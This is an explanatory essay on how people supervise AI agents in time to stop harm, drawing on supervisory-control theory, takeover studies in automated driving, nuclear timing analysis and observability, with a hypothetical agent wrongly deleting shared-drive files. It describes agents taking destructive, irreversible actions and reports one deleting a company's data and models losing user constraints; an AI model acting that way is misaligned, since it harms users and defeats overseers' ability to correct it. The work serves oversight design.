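# Two-Way Feedback Between People and AI Systems: What an Interface Must Convey for People to Intervene in Time

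## How a person and an AI system form a control loop

Two-way feedback between people and AI systems is the exchange of information and commands through which a person directs a machine that does the work. It has become more important with AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code, deleting files or sending messages. An agent can do harm faster than its user can read about it. The user can prevent that harm only if they learn of it, understand it, and give a command that takes effect in time. Engineers met the same problem decades earlier in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. They call the arrangement supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes.

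The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compared the operator of an automated plant to a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict definition, a computer closes its own control loop through sensors and effectors, while one or more people set its starting conditions, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it. An elevator door, about the simplest example, closes by itself unless an operator sees a passenger about to enter and presses the button that reverses it. A looser definition also includes a computer that only condenses data for a display, or expands a short command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of computer is at work, because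 the supervisor sees and acts only through it. The interface therefore limits what the supervisor can know and do.

In a hypothetical case, an employee tells an AI agent to tidy a shared drive that holds 60,000 files. The agent misjudges which files people still need and wrongly deletes 20 a second, a rate that would empty the drive in 50 minutes. Anyone with access can restore a file within 10 minutes of its deletion, after which it is permanently lost. Ten minutes after the agent starts deleting, it has deleted 12,000 files and the first losses become permanent. From then on, another 20 files are permanently lost every second.

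### The two channels

The AI system sends the person the state of the work (8,000 files deleted so far), forecasts (at this rate the drive will be empty in 43 minutes) and requests (such as permission to delete a folder). The person sends the system goals, corrections, stop commands and signs that they are present and able to act.

According to Sheridan and Hennessy, the system should give the supervisor all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form. It should alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention and suggest courses of action, or at least lay out the likely results of the alternatives. To do this, the system needs a model of its own workings and a model of how the supervisor makes decisions.

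Signs of a person's readiness matter because every message takes attention. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant in a grid control room consider the operator's mental availability and current task before it starts an exchange. In tense conditions it should interrupt less often, say less, and be easier to dismiss.

To control an AI system, a person needs both information about what it is doing and a way to intervene. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop, in which automated monitoring only supplies information. An employee who can read an agent's log but lacks permission to stop the agent is in an information loop. An employee who has a stop button but can't see what the agent is doing also lacks control, because they can't tell when to press it.

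### The parts of the loop

A control loop compares the state of something with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, observes the result and compares again. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) gives the example of a technician regulating an industrial oven, who compares the thermometer reading with a target temperature and turns dials or opens vents until the two match. An automatic controller can run the same loop with a sensor, a setpoint and a heater. With an AI agent, there are two loops, one around the other.

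| Part | Oven | The agent's own loop | The person's loop around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A set temperature | A tidy drive, as the agent reads the instruction | A tidy drive with no needed file lost |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Listing of the files | The agent's log on a screen |
| Controller | Comparison of reading and setpoint | The AI model | The person's judgement |
| Actuator | Heater, vents | Delete and move commands | Stop and restore commands |
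| Delay | Time for heat to reach the thermometer | A fraction of a second | Time to notice, decide, send a command and have it work |

The agent's loop runs much faster than the employee's. If the employee needs 30 seconds to notice the trouble and halt the agent, the agent makes 600 deletions during one cycle of the employee's loop. At that speed, the employee can correct only the process that produces the deletions, not each deletion individually.

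Delay can also come from the actuator. Marot and colleagues point out that power grid operators can switch line connections quickly, but starting up production sometimes takes a few hours. Some remedies therefore work only if the operator orders them before the problem occurs.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, put the joint loop into mathematics. In simplified notation, the world changes according to

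s′ = f(s, a, h)

where s is the state of the world now, a is the AI system's action, h is the person's action, and s′ is the state a moment later. The person and the AI system each have an internal state as well: the person's beliefs and intentions, and the system's encoding of the interaction so far. In general neither has access to the whole. On the shared drive, the agent has the record of deletions, while the employee knows that the accounts team still needs its old invoices. The two channels have to carry each piece to the side that lacks it.

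Bajcsy and Fisac also show why a moment that looks harmless can be decisive. A car that accelerates towards stopped traffic hasn't hit anything yet, but it may be about to enter a state in which braking can no longer prevent a collision. The last chance to intervene comes before the visible damage in this case, but ten minutes after it in the shared drive example.

### Before, during or after the action

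A supervisor can decide before each action, watch with the power to intervene, or review the work afterwards. The usual labels, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", leave it unclear which of these is meant. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces these spatial labels with a causal test of whether the process would produce its output without the person. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would but the person can prevent or change the result.

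An agent can request approval, pausing until the employee allows or refuses its next action, or it can offer a veto period and go ahead unless the employee objects. Baum and Laux treat this as a difference in kind, although an influential scale of automation places the two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as if theasecond only gave the machine a little more authority. The example supports Baum and Laux. When nobody is at the desk, an agent that needs approval waits and the work is delayed, while an agent with a veto period deletes the files. Approving every action can take a lot of time, though. An employee who spent three seconds on each of 60,000 requests would need 50 hours.

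Review afterwards usually affects the next decision rather than the one reviewed. In the setting of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers, which the students have already received. Baum and Laux distinguish this kind of review by whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, not by how much time has passed. It is useful to extend that criterion to include whether the person can still undo the effect. An employee who reads the log eight minutes after a deletion can still restore the file, but by the next morning can only change the agent's instructions.

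Some processes happen too fast for a person to correct them as they run. A driver cannot correct a car's emergency braking while it happens but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that live monitoring of AI agents defeats the autonomy that was the reason for delegating, so people should exercise control before and after the agent's work. For the shared drive, that might mean a rule that the agent halts after 100 deletions. Such a rule takes little effort to set and does not depend on anyone's attention, but it covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought of in advance, so live supervision may still be needed.

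Sheridan divides supervisory control into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with AI coding agents and asked them to draw their own workflows. The developers separated Monitor from a stage called Wait, in which the agent runs and the person does something else. During this stage, one developer started planning another task and another watched YouTube. The developers also made Review of the finished work a separate stage, whereas Sheridan counted it as part of monitoring.

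Park and colleagues then coded 30 online discussion threads and found 366 passages about Review, 74 about Wait and 73 about Monitor. These counts reflect what developers write about, in threads chosen for being rich in such discussion, and are weak evidence of how much time developers spend on each activity. Still, the observed sessions show that an agent's supervisor may choose to be away for long stretches, during which there is no live loop unless something calls the person back.

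### Control, training and explanation

The word "feedback" also covers feedback used to train a model, which cannot stop an action under way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training material. A single click can now do all three. When the employee refuses a deletion, the refusal saves the file, and a developer may later use that refusal to train the next model. The training may make a future agent more careful, but it cannot bring back a file that has already been deleted.

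The other is explanation after the fact, such as an agent's account of why it deleted the invoices. This may help someone write a better instruction, but it helps with the invoices only if it arrives while the employee can still restore them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates oversight into two layers. Real-time oversight means halting or overriding single outputs before harm occurs, while systemic oversight means looking for patterns, often over days or weeks, and leads to redesign or retraining. An organisation needs both, and strong systemic oversight does not make up for a missing stop command.

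### From "Ironies of Automation" to cybernetics in 2026

The idea that one theory could cover people and machines predates AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) looked back on the book *Cybernetics*, a study of control and communication in living organisms and machines, and warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers can follow.

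*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on the supervisor's position, draws on the study of industrial plants and flight decks. It describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Automation makes it harder both to monitor a system and to take over from it. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and an understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that understanding, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do so. The more basic problem with monitoring is that no one can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules if it makes decisions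 faster than a person can and from more factors. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the automatic system may mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. People who only watch also lose track of the situation. Bainbridge passed on a proposal for feedback from operator to computer, in which the computer would follow the operator's eye movements to check that the operator is scanning the right instruments.

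Bainbridge concluded that operators can handle a shutdown by hand if the process gives them several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own, so her paper describes mechanisms but gives no failure rates. Those mechanisms have remained relevant. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields that rely heavily on technology to look for where the ironies persist.

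It is less clear whether the old theory fits AI agents. Schrills and Franke hold that AI intensifies the familiar problems of automation without changing their structure. Park and colleagues are more inclined to see a change, because the systems Sheridan had in mind carried out instructions people specified, whereas a coding agent works out its own way to the goal. The developers in their study wrote a plan as the instruction, then discovered at Review where the agent had filled gaps by guessing. The control loop remains in both accounts, but how much of the goal the machine has to interpret changes.

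Schrills and Franke's Integrated Information Processing model takes up that point. It describes person and machine as two coupled loops with the same three functions: an input, a reference against which to compare it, and an output. For each function it names a quality of the coupling:

- Input adequacy exists when person and machine together have enough sufficiently correct information for the task. In emergency care, an algorithm can predict the resources a patient needs from health data, while staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more.
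- Reference consonance exists when the aims and methods of one do not contradict those of the other. They need not be identical. An agent that takes "tidy" to mean "delete what looks old" contradicts an employee who meant "sort into folders".
- Output operativity exists when both are able to act in a way that benefits the task. "High tariff now" is accurate, but "run the dishwasher at 22:00 to save €0.34" is something a householder can use.

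A person who senses that one of these three qualities is lacking runs a smaller loop to repair it. Programmers, for example, add logs and open tests to give a code assistant project facts it cannot access. Schrills and Franke present the model as a design heuristic and leave open whether the three qualities are independent, how to measure them, and whether they predict behaviour better than existing measures. The definitions also don't mention time, which is a gap for anyone concerned with prevention. An interface could do well on all three qualities and still not deliver its accurate, usable message about the first deleted file until the eleventh minute.

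### Five premises

The case for relying on a human supervisor, on which lawmakers already lean when they require human oversight, has to include the clock. It needs five premises:

1. The harm leaves some time between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can prevent or undo it.
2. The approach of the harm shows on the display.
3. The person notices the sign and understands it.
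4. The person's command arrives and takes effect within that time.
5. What the command does is enough to prevent the harm.

If all five premises hold, the supervisor prevents the harm. The loop fails if any premise fails, although luck or another safeguard may still save the files. Even when each premise is likely to hold, the chance that all five hold can be low. If each holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it hold, all five hold in 0.9⁵ of cases, or about 59 per cent.

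Recent frameworks divide the loop into similar steps. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether overseers detect it and interpret it correctly, whether they can act, and whether a workable intervention exists. They treat time mainly as one aspect of whether information is available and whether intervention is feasible. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing can fail through lagging indicators, decision-making through paralysis, and intervention through actions at the wrong moment. They also require "requisite variety", a cybernetic term for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal, and they count too little reaction time as a lack of it. Time deserves its own premise because a supervisor can have good information, sound judgement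 and full authority, and still act too late.

Each premise can fail on the shared drive while the other four look sound. If the drive kept no deleted files, every deletion would be final at once. If the screen showed only the word "Tidying" and a progress bar, the task would look successful to the employee. A log scrolling at 20 lines a second would show the facts, but few people could read it. A stop command might wait in a queue behind thousands of deletions the agent had already issued. Even if a stop works at the ten-minute mark, 12,000 files still have to be restored. Restoring them at one file a second would take three hours and twenty minutes, but the last of them expires in ten minutes.

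## The time available and the time a person needs

Whether a person can prevent a harm depends on two durations. The intervention window is the time from the first sign of trouble the person could see to the moment when nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer. The response time is the time the person and the system together need to notice the trouble, understand it, decide what to do, send a command and have it take effect. Writing W for the window and R for the response time, the person can prevent the harm only if

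R < W, where R = t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(command) + t(effect).

The time available to intervene starts when a sign of trouble becomes visible, which may be long after the trouble begins. A slow display therefore shortens that time even if the hazard stays the same.

### The shared drive, minute by minute

The agent on the shared drive deletes 1,200 files a minute, and each stays restorable for ten minutes. Suppose that the employee now has a single command that halts the agent and brings back every file that is still restorable. On a live display the first wrong deletion appears at once, so the window for that file is the full ten minutes. The employee might use seven of them like this:

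| Part of the response | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The employee looks up from other work and sees the deletions | 3 min |
| Understanding | The employee checks some file names and finds invoices that the accounts team needs | 2 min |
| Deciding | The employee chooses to halt the agent instead of giving it a new instruction | 30 s |
| Commanding | The employee finds the command and confirms it | 30 s |
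| Taking effect | The agent halts and the drive restores the files | 1 min |

By the end of the seventh minute, the agent has deleted 8,400 files. The oldest deletion can be undone for three more minutes, so every file can still be restored.

Now suppose that the employee has no live display and gets a summary every 15 minutes, and that the agent starts deleting files just after one arrives. The next summary is clear and arrives as a message, so the employee needs only three minutes to act on it, less than half as long as before. The command takes effect in minute 18, after 21,600 deletions. The drive can restore the 12,000 files deleted in the last ten minutes, but the other 9,600 are gone.

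Of those 9,600 files, the agent deleted 6,000 in the first five minutes, and they expired before the summary arrived. It deleted the other 3,600 between minutes 5 and 8, which left the employee less than three minutes to save any of them. The employee could have saved some of these by acting faster, but saving the first 6,000 would have required an earlier message.

The loss also depends on when the agent starts. If it starts at a random time between two summaries, the employee loses nothing in 7 cases out of 15, and the average loss is 2,560 files. Estimating the loss from the average wait of seven and a half minutes would give only 600. If the employee takes three minutes to respond, the summaries must come at least every seven minutes to rule out any loss.

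Engineers who study fires in nuclear power plants do similar accounting. Guidelines from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, start with a system time window, which runs from the start of the event until an action no longer helps. Analysts subtract the delay before operators receive the cue, and the remainder is the time available. The time required is the sum of cognition (detecting, diagnosing and deciding) and execution, which can include walking to a valve, collecting tools and putting on protective clothing. An action is feasible if the time required is less than the time available. The guidelines also define a margin:

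time margin = (time available − time required) / time required × 100%

With the live display, the employee has ten minutes and needs seven, which leaves a margin of three minutes, or 43 per cent of the time needed. The 15-minute summary arrives five minutes too late for the employee to intervene on the first file.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured response times most thoroughly in conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may do something else, such as watch a video. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request. Takeover time runs from that request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. The time budget runs from the same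 request to the point at which the car can no longer drive itself.

Takeover time leaves out the last part of the response time, in which the car slows down or changes lanes after the driver first brakes or steers.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a general takeover time. It reports mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. These figures come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which collected 520 values from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each value is the average for a group of drivers under one set of conditions, although the later review calls them takeover cases. Individual drivers therefore vary more than the range suggests.

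Takeover time depends heavily on the situation. Drivers in the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, while drivers in another experiment who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Comparing conditions within the same studies, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger time budget raised the mean takeover time by 1.35 seconds. They explain that drivers respond as fast as they think they need to, which can be slower than they are able to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so a short takeover time may mean that the situation was dangerous rather than that the driver was skilled.

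Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the measured times came from drivers who had already practised. A driver who gets a first request after months of uneventful trips is probably more like the participants on their first attempt. The published averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who never responded.

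It is unclear how well these results describe real roads. Liang and colleagues compare them with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall mean was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between real cars and simulators, but the two sets of data may also differ in their drivers, hazards and methods of measurement. Zhang and colleagues found that a simulator's realism had no significant effect on mean takeover time, but only five of their studies used real cars, so this finding provides little evidence about roads. The comparison is a reason to distrust any single figure, but it can't be used to convert simulator times into road times.

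### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer. This right skew raises the mean takeover time above the median, but even the mean is a poor guide to how much time the slower drivers need.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose, purely for illustration, that takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share of drivers who have made no input when a budget of b seconds runs out is

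P(T > b) = 1 − Φ(ln(b / 2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The mean is about 2.8 seconds.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 5.7 s | 5% |
| 7 s | 2% |
| 8 s | 1% |
| 11.7 s | 0.1% |

If drivers had only the mean takeover time to respond, two in five would be too late. Experiments commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds, two and a half times the mean, but about 2 per cent would still respond too late, or roughly 20,000 in a million takeovers.

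The result is worse if the budget also has to cover the time a command takes to work. Nuclear analysts use a formula of the same kind for the chance that a crew fails to respond, which Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, sets out as

P = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ)

Here T½ is the crew's median response time, σ is the log standard deviation, and T is the time window minus the time needed to carry out the action. If braking takes two of the seven seconds, the driver has five to respond. With T = 5 and the same median and spread, the formula gives a failure rate of about 8 per cent, four times as high as before.

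Even this calculation covers only ordinary slowness. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that their data cannot show which time budget is safe. A late driver may still avoid a crash because the car can begin to reduce the risk by itself. However, *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that if many cars do this at once, they can cause congestion or accidents.

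The NRC guidelines use an example to show how analysts should handle skewed completion times. The quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but all 65 crews who have tried it finished within 35, so analysts should use 35 minutes rather than 20. The slowest of 65 times is only an estimate of the tail of the distribution, but it is much closer than the average to what a safety case needs.

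### Too little time and too much

Liang and colleagues argue that a car can ask for help too early as well as too late, so the relation between time budget and outcome follows an inverted U. If the budget is much shorter than the time drivers need, they brake or steer too hard, and some crash. With more time, they can take in the traffic, and the outcome improves. Beyond some point, extra seconds add little safety, and the outcome slowly declines. Drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, or turn back to what they were doing.

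There is good evidence for the rising side of the curve, but the falling side is less certain. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from a qualitative reading of the literature and call for experiments to measure it. Part of the decline arises because they count comfort and efficiency as outcomes, along with safety. Preferred and recommended time budgets also vary. Older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15, while researchers in another tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10. For preventing harm, the main danger of a long budget is that people stop treating the request as urgent.

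No fixed number of seconds fits every case. Liang and colleagues compiled a sample of experiments in which the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. One team judged 7 seconds too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable between 100 and 130.

### Fitting the time to the person

An adaptive time budget changes with the driver and the situation. Liang and colleagues define it as

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

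The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after the first input and allows for errors in the prediction. In the experiments the review compares, the mean takeover time is 2.65 seconds, and subtracting average takeover times from recommended budgets leaves a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds. The driver's first input would therefore come less than a third of the way through the budget.

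The same researchers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint, tested the idea in a driving simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). In the study, 57 people took over a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, seven seconds before it would reach a crash site. They did this nine times each, with three densities of traffic and three levels of a memory task. Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, and drivers generally said they would have liked more than seven seconds. Buffers of five to six seconds were associated with the best results for both safety and comfort.

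Every driver in that experiment had the same seven seconds, so a buffer of five to six seconds means only that the driver responded within one to two. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of having more time from the advantages of being a quick driver or facing an easier situation. Researchers would have to vary the time budget to separate them.

From the drivers' stated preferences, Liang and colleagues derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule matched those preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. No driver experienced a budget that the rule had set, so its effect on safety is unknown. It also has an odd feature. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in all, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1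 seconds, gets only 8.40. A straight line that the researchers fitted to the same preferences avoids the jump:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

To use any such rule, the car needs information about the driver before it asks for help. Possible sources include pedal and steering-wheel sensors, cameras that follow the eyes and head, and wearables that record heart rate. In the 2026 review, Liang and colleagues rate sensors of physical readiness, such as those in the wheel and pedals, as widely validated, and measures of mental state as still emerging. In the text, they describe cameras that track visual attention as ready for use, but in a table they list them as emerging. Wu and colleagues add that movement and changing light corrupt camera and body-sensor data, that several data streams are difficult to align in time, and that models trained mostly in simulators may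 not work as well on roads.

If the car mistakes a drowsy driver for an alert one, it requests a takeover too late. The opposite mistake makes the request a few seconds too early, which is less serious. The prediction should therefore err towards overestimating how long the driver needs.

The car must also detect the problem early enough to give the driver the time needed. Under the two-part rule, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds would get 8.85 seconds, during which a car moving at 100 kilometres an hour travels 246 metres. If the car's sensors first detect an obstacle at 194 metres, the driver can get only seven seconds at that speed. Liang and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to situations that are not time-critical. Sudden hazards, such as another car cutting in, call for an immediate takeover request or for evasive action by the car itself.

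An AI agent working for someone at a desk could apply the same formula. Before a risky step, it would estimate how soon its user could respond, perhaps from recent typing, whether its own window is open, or the answer to a short prompt. Recent typing shows the user is at the computer but not that they are following the agent, just as a hand on the steering wheel does not show that a driver has looked at the road. With no sign that the user is there, the agent has no basis for assuming any particular response time.

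### When a late correction adds to the error

A late correction can also do harm, because it responds to a situation that has since changed. An employee working from a 15-minute-old list might restore a folder that a colleague has already rebuilt and overwrite the colleague's new work.

With repeated corrections the harm can grow. Suppose that an operator keeps the water in a tank at a target level but sees a reading that is τ seconds old. Let x(t) be the number of litres above the target at time t. The operator removes water at a rate proportional to the excess on the display, so

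x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

where k is the fraction of the displayed error that the operator corrects each second. Without delay, any positive k would bring the level smoothly back to the target, and a larger k would do it faster. With a delay, the operator goes on removing water after the tank has reached the target, because the display still shows an excess.

To find where this becomes unstable, try a solution of the form x(t) = e^(λt). Substituting it into the equation gives

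λ = −k e^(−λτ)

The error shrinks if every solution λ has a negative real part. On the boundary between shrinking and growing, λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω, and the equation splits into two:

cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k sin(ωτ)

As k rises from zero, these first hold when ωτ = π/2, which makes ω equal to k. The loop is therefore stable only if

kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

*An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (2024) states the same bound. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, shows that an error that is constant until corrections begin declines without overshooting if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If kτ is between 0.37 and the stability limit of 1.57, the error swings around the target by smaller and smaller amounts.

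For a delay of ten seconds, k must be below 0.157 per second, so the operator can correct at most about 16 per cent of the displayed error each second. To avoid any overshoot the limit is under 4 per cent. Suppose that the tank has been 100 litres too full for some time when the operator begins:

| Share of displayed error corrected per second | kτ | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | The excess falls to 70 litres after 10 seconds and about 45 after 20, and never changes sign |
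| 10% | 1 | The tank is 50 litres short after 20 seconds, then settles in shrinking swings |
| 20% | 2 | The tank is 150 litres short after 15 seconds and about 208 litres too full after 34, and the swings keep growing |

In the last case, the operator who works hardest to fix the problem ends up with twice the original error.

Real delays vary, which can lower the limit on k. According to Haskovec, if the delays follow an exponential distribution, k times the average delay must be at most 0.25, instead of 0.37, to avoid oscillation. With an average delay of ten seconds, the limit on k falls from about 3.7 to 2.5 per cent a second.

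The equation describes someone who keeps adjusting in proportion to what the display shows, such as a person who repeatedly raises and lowers the amount an AI agent spends on advertising. If the spending figures are 15 minutes old, correcting more than about a tenth of the displayed error each minute makes the swings in spending grow. The equation does not describe a single stop command, which may come too late but cannot set off such swings. An operator who remembers recent corrections and waits for them to appear on the display can do better than the equation predicts.

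### From seconds in a car to hours at a desk

One objection to applying this research to AI agents is that driving is a special case. A driver sits at the controls, performs a familiar task and has seconds to act, but an agent may work for hours while its user does something else.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions and found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working for longer on its own. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures appear in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

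The time available to intervene can be much shorter than the task. An agent can work for three hours and do its only irreversible damage in a few seconds. When an AI agent deleted data belonging to the company PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. A long task may even make a timely response less likely, because the user has more opportunity to leave.

Under the nuclear guidelines, analysts compare time required with time available in the same way for events that last hours as for shorter ones. In one example, the system time window is six hours and the cue comes after 90 minutes, which leaves four and a half hours for an action that takes 35 minutes. With so much time to spare, a rough upper estimate of the time required is enough. Analysts need a more precise estimate when the two durations are close, because a few minutes can then determine whether the action is finished in time.

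The objection does hold for the specific numbers. Nothing in the driving research suggests that an office worker will respond to an agent within 2.72 seconds, or that a six-second buffer would suit that worker. Response times are probably also spread differently, because a driver is almost always in the car, while an agent's user may be at lunch. Suppose an employee responds in three minutes nine times out of ten and is away for an hour the tenth time. The mean response time is 8.7 minutes, which fits inside the ten-minute window on the shared drive. But one time in ten, all 60,000 files are permanently lost before the employee returns.

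Organisations that rely on people to stop AI agents therefore need measurements from their own workplaces. Other NRC guidance, on manual actions by plant staff during a fire, calls for timed demonstrations in which staff perform the steps as far as possible. An organisation could similarly introduce a harmless simulated fault without warning, at different times of day, and record how long it takes for the stop command to take effect. The results should include trials in which nobody responds.

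## The state of the system and how a person can know it

A person can use the intervention window only if the display changes when something goes wrong. That depends on how the display relates to the system's state, which is the set of facts that determines what the system will do next.

### Observability

Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows the commands sent to it can work out its state from what it displays over some finite time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the term around 1960, with an exact test for linear systems. Write s(t) for the state at step t, a list of n numbers, and y(t) for the display:

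s(t + 1) = A s(t) and y(t) = C s(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes which parts of it reach the display. Successive readings therefore equal C s(0), CA s(0), CA² s(0) and so on. If the first n readings contain n independent equations, the observer can solve for all n unknowns in the initial state s(0). This requires the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ to have rank n.

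When a system fails this test, at least two different states produce the same display for as long as anyone watches. Suppose the agent on the shared drive can either move a file into an archive folder or delete it, and the screen shows only how many files it has processed. If it has moved m files and deleted d, the screen shows y = m + d. A reading of 8,000 could mean that the agent has archived 8,000 files or deleted 8,000. If the agent pauses, further readings add no information. Showing the number of files still on the drive as well would let a person tell the two cases apart, because archiving leaves that number at 60,000 and deleting lowers it.

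Other states become visible only over time. Suppose the screen shows the number of files left, and the employee wants to know whether the agent is still deleting. A single reading of 52,000 isn't enough. With a second reading of 50,800 a minute later, the employee can work out that the agent is deleting 1,200 files a minute, so the system is observable. However, Kalman's definition requires only that the state can be determined within some finite time. With the 15-minute summaries, the second reading would come too late to save files deleted just after the first.

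An AI model's full internal state contains billions of numbers, but a supervisor needs only the part that bears on whether to intervene. Even that part can disappear because of an ordinary programming choice. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a formal language for programming agents. Under one of the language's rules, an agent drops any task on which it can make no further progress, so a task disappears from the task list in the same way whether it succeeded or failed. Archibald and colleagues labelled each task as pending, active, success or failure, and used software to check every reachable state of a small example, a drone sent to retrieve an object. The logic of the labels worked as intended in all 44 states, but nobody tested whether a person working with the drone would read the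 labels correctly.

### What an agent's supervisor has to be able to read

Archibald and colleagues' labels cover only the status of a task. Someone who may have to stop an agent and repair its work needs several other pieces of information.

| Part of the state | Example on the shared drive | What can happen if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The goal as the agent now holds it | "Keep only files opened this year" | The employee thinks the agent is still sorting |
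| Restrictions still in force | "Leave the Accounts folder alone" | The agent has lost the restriction and nobody knows |
| Current step | Deleting from folder 14 of 90 | Harmless preparation and permanent damage look alike |
| Permissions held | Can delete in every folder | The employee underestimates how far an error can spread |
| Effects already caused | 8,000 files deleted | The employee doesn't know what to restore |
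| Effects pending | 3,000 deletions in a queue | The agent halts but the deletions go on |
| Uncertainty | 400 files may not be duplicates | A guess looks like a fact |
| Who has control | Agent running, employee has not paused it | Each side relies on the other, or both act at once |
| Age of the information | Count taken 12 seconds ago | The employee responds to a situation that has passed |

The display should show the goal and the restrictions because the agent's version of them can change during a long session. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so coding agents have often compressed earlier work into a summary. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 Astra model, it acknowledged that each compression could leave out details, such as why an earlier repair had failed. Its coding agent, Codex, can now keep notes and search the earlier text instead. OpenAI also reported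 that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent to steer them as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. When this happens, the employee's original instruction is still at the top of the window, so the screen looks right even though the agent is working from a different version.

A restriction is an instruction that the agent should follow, while a permission is something the computer system allows it to do. An agent told to leave the invoices alone may still have permission to delete them. In that case, the invoices are safe only if the agent retains and follows the instruction. The employee can check the agent's permissions in the drive's access settings without asking the agent.

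A person has to read several of these items together. At 20 deletions a second, a count of 8,000 that is 12 seconds old is 240 too low. If the stop command only prevents the agent from issuing new deletions, and 3,000 are still in the queue, the total will reach 11,240. An employee who planned to restore 8,000 files would leave more than a quarter of the deleted files unrestored.

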